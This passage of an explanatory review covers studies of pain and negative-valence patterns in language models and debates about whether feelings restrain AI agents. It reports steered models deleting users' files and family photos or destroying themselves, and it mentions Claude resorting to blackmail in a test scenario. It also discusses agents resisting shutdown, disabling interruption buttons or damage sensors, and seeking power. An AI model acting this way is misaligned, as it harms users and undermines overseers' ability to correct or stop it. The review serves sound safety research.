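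The model's activity separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, almost from the first layer. This is unsurprising because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a simple word count also captured much of the difference. Bianco and Shiller got better evidence from steering. When they pushed the activity along the line between the two kinds of prompt, the model's preference between 2 and 3 shifted, most strongly in the later of the layers they examined. However, the prompts attached pain to 3 and pleasure to 2, so the pattern may partly reflect which number the prompt singled out.

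### Separating pain from fear and negativity

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a more general representation of pain in 25 models that anyone can download. They wrote 100 sentences about pain and 100 controls. The pain was physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive (such as failing at a task again and again). The controls described fear, anger, disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts.

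pain pattern = average activity for the pain sentences − average activity for the control sentences

They then removed the features that varied most among the controls. With the more natural of two sets of sentences, a randomly chosen pain sentence matched the final pattern better than a randomly chosen control at least 93% of the time in every model. Sentences about painless injuries fell in between, so the pattern may respond slightly to injury as well as to pain.

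Pain overlaps heavily with fear and negative emotion in the models that Tagliabue and colleagues studied. They scored the similarity between patterns on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. When they compared every emotion with neutral sentences, pain scored 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. For the later experiments, they used a pain pattern with most of this overlap removed. They had subtracted sentences about fear and negative emotion from it, so its scores were bound to be low, at 0.12 and 0.21.

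*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the sentence test shows that models represent pain. Much older word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, also separate pain sentences from everyday statements fairly well. Tagliabue and colleagues answer that word vectors don't reproduce their other main result. Across 420 short conversations, the pain pattern was stronger than average when a user insulted or manipulated the model (+0.43 standard deviations) and weaker when the user described their own suffering (−0.60). The patterns for fear and negative emotion were weaker in the first case and stronger in the second. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found support for this contrast in some early and middle layers of the models he tested, but contradictory results in the late layers.

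### The relief button

People and animals in pain will often give something up for relief. Tagliabue and colleagues designed a button experiment to test whether steered models would do the same. They used three versions of the Qwen 2.5 model, with about 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They first trained the models to stop answering that an AI feels no pain, so the results may not apply to the public versions.

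The model had to choose between a button that "relieves your pain" but harms someone and a switch that does nothing. In half of the trials with the pain pattern, the relief button turned the steering off, and in the other half it didn't. For comparison, the researchers also ran trials with random patterns of the same strength or with no pattern added. The table shows how often the two larger models chose the harmful button first.

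| Harm that comes with relief | 32B: pain | 32B: random | 32B: no steering | 72B: pain | 72B: random | 72B: no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worse next answer for the user | 25% | 19% | 1% | 68% | 39% | 2% |
| Deleting the user's files | 30% | 21% | 0% | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| Deleting the user's poems and photos of their children | 55% | 15% | 0% | 71% | 33% | 0% |

The smallest model chose to delete the photos 27% of the time even without steering, so its results are harder to interpret.

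The revised version of the paper rejects the interpretation that the models were desperate for relief. When relief harmed nobody, the 32B model chose it 56% of the time with the pain pattern, compared with 86% without steering. When a button only deleted the photos and promised no relief, the model with the pain pattern still chose it 75% of the time.

The results with the fake button don't support the relief explanation either. The model was much more likely to press the button again when the first press had failed to turn off the pain pattern, but the difference was almost as large with a random pattern (52 percentage points) as with the pain pattern (58). The difference therefore shows only that the model behaves differently while someone is steering it. J. E. Allchin and two co-authors repeated and extended the experiment and also concluded that the choices did not depend on relief.

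Further tests on the 32B model compared pain with other emotions. None of these choices offered relief.

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the photos instead of doing nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the photos instead of turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the photos instead of the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
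| Destroy itself instead of turning on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Give a false answer instead of an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Ferrara, a second researcher, replicated the result for the choice between the photos and the lamp. The same model deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with sadness.

In these experiments, the pain pattern removed the model's usual avoidance of harm, including harm to itself. The model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pattern and 137 without it, so it was not simply too confused to answer. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the model with the pain pattern named the harmful one in reply to both questions 52% of the time. Its choices therefore don't clearly show a preference for harm, and some may reflect a tendency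 to name the harmful button whatever the question.

The effect also depends on keeping the steering strength within a narrow range. At half the usual strength, the model mostly chose as it would without steering. At one and a half times the usual strength, its choices depended on which button the prompt mentioned first.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pattern may resemble the passivity of animals that received shocks they could not escape and later failed to use an exit. This would explain why the model did not seek relief, but it fits the other choices less well, because a model that had given up should have no preference between the photos and the lamp.

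### Bad states that models avoid or remove

A more general negative pattern produces behaviour closer to avoidance. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They added a pleasant or unpleasant pattern during the visits to one zone, then stopped adding it and asked the models where to continue. The models tended to choose that zone if the pattern had been pleasant and avoid it if the pattern had been unpleasant.

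Steering also changed what the models wrote, so their choices might have been a response to their own gloomy descriptions. Berg and Kaiser ruled this out by using descriptions written without steering and adding the pattern only while the model reread them. The pattern still affected the choice even though the words were identical in every condition, and this result was robust in five of the seven models. However, the effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit. The models seem to have treated the zone as a bad place for anyone, rather than remembering feeling bad there themselves.

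The researchers then gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for removing an unexplained "adjustment" to its activity. It removed negative patterns more often than random ones, and removed stronger negative patterns more often than weaker ones. It did not seek out positive patterns. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same test with their pain pattern, the model removed it on 2% to 5% of turns, compared with 7% to 9% for random patterns. In separate runs, it removed the general negative pattern on 21% to 35% of turns. Whether a model tries to escape a bad state therefore seems to depend on how researchers construct that state. *AI Wellbeing*, from the Center for AI Safety, also reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can, though its experiments used experiences such as hostile conversations instead of a pain pattern.

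Punishment during training can also produce effects that look like restraint. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models that learned to navigate a maze of emoji that had no obvious emotional meaning. Some emoji earned a reward and others a punishment. The researchers recorded the models' activity for each and used those patterns to steer the models in unrelated tasks.

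The punishment pattern made the models less certain, more likely to refuse requests, and more likely to go over their reasoning repeatedly. In the terms used for people, it interrupted, slowed and sometimes ended goal pursuit. The reward pattern had the opposite effects.

Both patterns affected models that had never seen the maze, so the training seems to have used something the models had already learned, which the researchers interpret as an estimate of how well the model is doing at its goals. The effects also mostly remained when the models learned the maze from examples instead of rewards and punishments. The patterns may therefore have more to do with success and failure in general than with punishment.

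A model can have such a pattern without it affecting the model's choices. In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, the pattern had almost no effect on the choices of an OLMo model that had only learned to predict text. The effect appeared mainly after the developers had trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. A model may learn from text what it means for things to go badly, then learn to act on this during later training.

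### From steering to ordinary use

Steering shows how a pattern can affect a model at a strength the experimenter chooses, but the pattern may have little influence in ordinary conversations. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 140 conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model. Such conversations activate the pain pattern without steering, but in 560 first choices the model never chose the button that deletes a family's photos. Deleting them is an extreme act, though, so a milder option might have revealed a smaller effect.

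The researchers also tried removing the pain pattern. In 24 of the 25 models, this made no difference to how the model responded to hostile users. This is only weak evidence that the pattern has no ordinary role, because the models showed little distress to begin with, which left little for the removal to reduce.

The case for an ordinary role is stronger for Claude's "desperate" pattern. The pattern was more active in the versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, and subtracting it stopped the blackmail. But subtracting a fixed amount can push a pattern below its normal level, which isn't the same as removing it. The scenario was also a test built to tempt the model. Tagliabue and colleagues expect the leading models to recognise their button task as a test too, which could hide any effect the pattern would have. Their results come from older and smaller models, and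 Sonnet 4.5 is no longer among Anthropic's newest, so the rates may not apply to the systems people use now.

Ferrara added a pattern of internal activity associated with pain to language models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The 32B model did not mention pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. Two smaller models did only slightly better, and they could have inferred most of what they reported by rereading their own answers. Yet a simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

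After Ferrara trained the smaller models on labelled examples, they named the added state correctly on every new task. The models already had the information, so a model's failure to mention pain is poor evidence that the pattern is absent. But a correct answer after this training doesn't show that the model feels pain, because the training taught it which word to use for each pattern. The models' behaviour doesn't show it either, because steering might only make a model play a character who is in pain, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge.

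## Whether artificial agents lack the restraint that feelings give people

Some writers think artificial agents are dangerous because they lack the feelings that hold people back. Crable (2026), in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, compares AI with human sociopaths. Sociopaths care little about other people's pain but at least fear consequences for themselves, whereas AI systems are "not inhibited by personal pain or a fear of death". The argument behind this comparison has three steps:

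1. Feelings such as fear and pain keep people from pursuing their goals without limit.
2. Artificial agents have no feelings.
3. Therefore, nothing comparable keeps artificial agents from pursuing their goals without limit.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that only feelings can limit an agent in this way. A critic can reject that assumption, deny that feelings restrain people, or deny that artificial agents lack anything like feelings.

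### Goals without drives

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) defends the argument by comparing AI with psychopathy. It gives the example of an AI system that told a person it wasn't a robot because lying served its goal, and that showed no embarrassment. But many people lie without embarrassment, and the comparison is loose because people with psychopathy still have strong feelings such as anger.

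The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more careful reason to worry. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very capable machine built to make paperclips would not stop just because paperclips are unimportant. Bostrom also argues that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, an idea that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines. A machine could pursue these aims without fearing death or enjoying power.

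In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and that people seek dominance because they evolved as social primates. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun therefore see no reason why these systems would want to take over, which implies that a machine without feelings also has less that needs restraining.

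The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known reply is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so the errand itself gives the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this reason applies only when the benefits of resisting outweigh the drawbacks by the agent's own standard, and that a trained system might not act on it. If resisting takes more effort than the coffee is worth, the robot should let someone switch it off.

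Another gap in Zador and LeCun's argument is that language models learned from text by people who evolved, so they can imitate self-preservation without having evolved themselves. Claude may have resorted to blackmail only because it was acting like a threatened character in a story, but the executive would still have been blackmailed.

### Feelings that drive people on

The argument is also based only on feelings that restrain people. Someone who has lost money on a share may sell it because she is afraid of losing more, or keep it because she can't bear to admit the mistake. A trading program with no feelings would lack both her fear and her pride, so it could be either more or less cautious than she is.

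The results of the experiments on Claude were similarly mixed. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, while weakening the "desperate" pattern prevented it. Removing every emotion pattern could therefore make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on which patterns matter most in the situation.

### Limits that need no feeling

A trading program can also have limits that don't depend on emotion. Its account might hold £50,000, with no way to borrow more. It might have a rule to sell everything after losing £10,000, or a second objective that lowers its score for risky trades. Simon made much the same point about people when he listed ways of stopping an activity that require only a clock or a checklist. Because such limits can restrain an agent without feelings, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

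Punishment may not require feelings either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to apply legal liability to AI agents, considers the objection that penalties work on people through frustrated desires, fear and pain. It replies that an agent only has to be goal-directed, meaning its behaviour tends to bring about particular results. A fine takes money the agent could have used for its goal, so a capable agent should avoid actions that lead to fines. This works only if the agent expects to be caught, and Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to hide its actions.

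Limits that don't depend on feelings can still fail. If the trading program can change its own loss limit, it may raise it to keep trading. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes three theorems showing that agents that meet fairly modest conditions of rational choice often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button, or try to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. The paper concludes that regulators should also require limits outside the agent, such as permissions that restrict what it can do whether or not it cooperates. For the trading program, the empty bank account is a better limit than an instruction to stop spending.

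*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers the stranger solution of making shutdown the agent's main goal. The developers would make this goal so hard to reach that only an agent more powerful than they expected could switch itself off. The obvious danger is that an agent might misbehave to make people shut it down, as the theorems suggest some agents would.

### A cost of 3 and a firm stop

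A limit that works like a cost has a different weakness. Suppose designers give a robot a "pain cost" of 3 for any action that damages its arm, and the robot subtracts this cost from the value of the action:

Action worth 2: 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot doesn't do it.

Action worth 1,000: 1,000 − 3 = 997, so the robot does it.

A rule against damaging the arm, whatever the gain, would prevent both actions. MaxPain also subtracts predicted harm from predicted reward, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the harm. Designers could raise the penalty for damage to 1,001, but the agent would still take an action worth 2,000. A program's score can keep rising unless somebody caps it. If designers capped the value of every action at 2, a penalty of 3 would always be enough. Satiation similarly limits the value of rewards for people, since a tenth sandwich is worth little to someone who has eaten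 nine.

Firm stops have drawbacks too. The rule that protects the robot's arm would also prevent it from damaging the arm to pull a child out of a fire. And because almost any movement carries some risk, a rule against all risk would keep the robot from moving. Suppose the designers therefore allow any action with less than a 1% chance of damage, and the robot takes 100 separate risks of 0.9% each:

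chance of damage = 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ = about 0.6, or 60%

The robot has never broken the rule, but it will probably damage its arm. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the total risk over a whole day or task.

### What pain does, according to Klein and Bain

Whether a machine signal could serve the same function as pain depends partly on what pain does for people. Colin Klein thinks a pain is a command from the body. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, is an order to keep weight off it. Bain (2017), in *Review of Klein, Colin. What the Body Commands*, explains that Klein bases this view on people who can't feel pain. Klein thinks they die young mostly because they don't give small injuries the rest needed to heal. They lack a motive to rest, and Klein argues that commands motivate people in a way that information doesn't. When two people are moving a sofa, "Drop your end!" works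 better than a description of the problem.

Klein groups pain with hunger, thirst and itching, sensations that leave a person some choice about when and how to respond, but much less about whether to respond. *What the Body Commands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares pain to a general's standing order to protect a bridge "at all costs". But Klein also accepts that a more urgent command can take priority, as when someone with a sore toe meets a bear.

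The philosopher David Bain thinks unpleasant pain is an evaluation (*Pains that Don't Hurt*, 2014). In his account, a person in unpleasant pain has a bodily experience that represents part of the body as damaged or in danger, and also represents the damage as bad. Representing the damage as bad makes the pain unpleasant and motivates the person to protect the body. Stronger motives can override this one, so his account also allows the runner to continue.

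Both philosophers have to explain why people with pain asymbolia don't seem to mind their pain. Bain compares two explanations to two ways a security system can fail after detecting a burglar: the alarm doesn't sound, or it sounds and nobody responds.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that patients with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it, have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. One patient was nearly run over by a lorry even though he recognised its horn. In *Imperativism*, a blog post about his book, Klein compares such patients' pains to the edicts of a deposed king. The body still issues commands, but the patient no longer accepts its authority. Klein recalls a similar experience when he was 13 and doctors gave him morphine for a broken ankle. He still felt the pain but no longer cared about it or about the surgery ahead.

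Bain agrees that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but he thinks this keeps their pain from being unpleasant. Someone who sees a rock falling towards a vase won't be afraid for the vase unless he cares about it. Similarly, a patient who doesn't care about his body can feel that his hand is damaged without the damage seeming bad. This would explain why he smiles and leaves his hand in scalding water. Bain objects that Klein can't easily explain this, because it is unclear why someone in unpleasant pain would need to care about his body before pulling his hand away.

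The case reports can't settle the disagreement. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the reports are rare and ambiguous, and that some patients said a pinprick didn't hurt at all. They point out that people on morphine report feeling pain without minding it much more often, though they are not ideal witnesses.

Both theories imply that a warning has little effect on an agent that doesn't already care about what is in danger. Suppose a robot's sensor correctly detects that its arm is overheating, but the robot continues to work. On Klein's account, the sensor needs to issue a command that the robot treats as binding. On Bain's, the robot has to represent the overheating as bad, which it can do only if the condition of its arm matters to it. A more accurate sensor would not help in either case. A robot that met one of these conditions would still not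 necessarily be in pain, because both theories are about experiences.

A reader of Klein's post objected that someone running from a wolf on a sore ankle will keep limping even if he has decided that the ankle doesn't matter. In this case, pain seems more like being pushed out of a plane than being ordered to jump. Klein replied that people can't easily reason themselves out of caring about their bodies. But if some pain does work like a push, the equivalent in a robot might be a simpler design, a switch that cuts power to the motor when it overheats, whatever the robot's program has calculated.

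### How artificial agents differ from people

A person has only one body and can't start again after destroying it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, point out that most reinforcement-learning programs can, because the simulation resets whenever they "die". Language models also run as many copies at once, so stopping one copy destroys very little. Such agents have no obvious equivalent of a fear of death. But people mostly want artificial agents to avoid harming others, and a body would give an agent a direct stake only in its own injuries, just as a surgeon's sense of pain protects only her own body from the scalpel.

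Human feelings also last. A runner's ache can continue for several kilometres, and thirst grows until she drinks. Goldenberg and Gross object that Claude's emotion patterns don't produce such lasting changes. But ordinary software can easily keep a record of failed attempts. A counter can pause an agent after 20 of them even if nothing in the model resembles frustration.

Learning is a more serious difference. A child who burns her hand may avoid stoves for years, but a language model usually can't learn from its mistakes in this way, because developers fix its parameters before people use it. If it deletes the wrong file one day, it will be just as likely to do so the next unless someone retrains it or saves a note for it to read. If guilt mainly serves to teach people what to do next time, as Baumeister and colleagues argue, then an emotion pattern that disappears when the conversation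 ends can't serve that purpose. Reinforcement-learning programs such as MaxPain do learn from harm while they act, but they may have to cause some harm before they learn to avoid it.

Language models also get their emotion patterns from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models learned about hunger and fatigue the same way, although a model doesn't need food. A model may therefore hesitate because a nervous character would, even if the model has nothing to lose. This kind of restraint could disappear when the character changes. Crable reports that Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student, needed only a little prompting to make chatbots behave like sociopaths, while strong prompts to be kind left them fairly neutral.

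Finally, developers can edit a model's internal signals directly. People can dull their feelings with drugs or alcohol, but they can't reduce guilt by a chosen amount without changing anything else. Developers could in principle strengthen a useful pattern in every copy of a model, which might make its restraint more reliable than a person's. But anyone else with the model's parameters could weaken the same pattern, so the restraint would depend on who controls the model.

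### Removing the signal and leaving the harm

Both people and artificial agents may get rid of a warning without dealing with its cause. A runner can take a painkiller and keep damaging her knee. Klein tentatively suggests that pain becomes unpleasant when people command themselves not to have it. If so, the runner has two commands, one to protect the knee and one to end the pain, and the painkiller satisfies only the second.

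The robot with the pain cost of 3 could do the same. Suppose an action is worth 2 and the robot can disable its damage sensor at a cost of 1:

Sensor working: 2 − 3 = −1

Sensor disabled: 2 − 1 = +1

The robot gains by disabling the sensor and damaging its arm. Raising the pain cost to 100 wouldn't help, because the robot would still gain 1 by disabling the sensor. The result changes if the robot's score counts the damage itself:

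Sensor disabled, damage counted: 2 − 1 − 3 = −2

Now the robot has no reason to touch the sensor. But designers usually have to measure damage with a sensor too, and the robot may be able to interfere with that one. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a similar problem, in which a program might learn to disable the red button people use to interrupt it.

Bain's theory suggests why people don't always make this mistake. If pain represents damage to the knee as bad, a runner who cares about her knee knows that a painkiller hasn't solved the problem. Critics object that the theory then makes taking any painkiller look like suppressing a report of damage instead of treating the damage, even though taking one for a harmless headache is sensible. Unlike the robot in the example, whose goal involves only the number from its sensor, the runner cares about both her pain and her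 knee.

### Building vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019) propose giving robots something of their own to lose, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Their robots would regulate their internal state as living things do, a process called homeostasis. A robot made of soft material with built-in sensors could detect a cut in its "skin" and repair it. Man and Antonio Damasio, who also developed the somatic marker hypothesis, think such a robot might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would help it evaluate its own actions and cope with unfamiliar situations.

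According to Crable, Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Undesirable actions would disturb the balance and good ones would restore it. Someone would still have to decide which actions count as undesirable, so the AI couldn't learn how to treat people from vulnerability alone.

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, make the most direct case that vulnerability would restrain a machine. They argue that an agent that has experienced irreversible losses would become cautious about drastic actions that are hard to undo, such as smashing a jar rather than opening it, even when the possible reward is large. Unlike a fixed pain penalty, this caution should grow with the amount of irreversible harm.

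The experiments so far support narrower claims. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a neural network whose workings depended on the objects it was classifying. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels changed over time, especially when they changed quickly. This is evidence that vulnerability can help a program learn, but the experiment did not test whether vulnerability makes a program show restraint.

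*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested whether simulated agents would share food. Agents that regulated only their own internal state did not learn to share, even when they could observe their partner's state. They shared only when their partner's state directly affected their own. This result supports Man and Damasio's view that a safe robot would need empathy as well as feelings. But the experimenters built the connection between the agents, so the result doesn't show that vulnerable machines would come to care about people without being designed to.

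The main safety objection is that a machine that wants to survive may resist shutdown. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit this risk but think that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. But their own definitions make the problem worse. They describe the end of an agent as infinitely irreversible, so an agent that strongly avoids irreversible events has an especially strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown. They also want agents to maximise their own influence over the future, which is close to what people fear about power-seeking AI. They reply that agents will find cooperation more useful than conflict. That may be true while an agent depends on people, but they give less reason to expect it of an agent that can manage without people.

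Man and Damasio respond to the safety objection by proposing that robots feel empathy. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* summarises their rules for robots as "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and calls the idea a bit optimistic. An empathetic robot could also block out signs of harm without addressing the harm. If a patient's groans disturb the robot's internal balance, it could restore that balance by turning off its microphone instead of treating the patient.

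*Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for strict safety and ethical limits on machines with emotion-like systems. One safeguard it lists is a supervisory circuit that would suppress these systems when their responses become unsafe, but the survey found no working example of such a circuit.

A machine with feelings would also raise the question of its own welfare. As Tagliabue and colleagues note, on most views of moral status, a being matters morally if it has pleasant or unpleasant experiences. If Man and Damasio succeeded in building a robot that really feels, its owners could make it suffer, and perhaps thousands of copies of it too. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

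Whether a machine could have the protection that pain provides without the suffering depends partly on a dispute between Klein and Bain. Klein thinks a pain can motivate people without being unpleasant, as when a mild ache makes someone shift in a chair. Bain suspects that mild aches are mildly unpleasant. If Klein is right, designers might be able to build a protective signal that isn't unpleasant.
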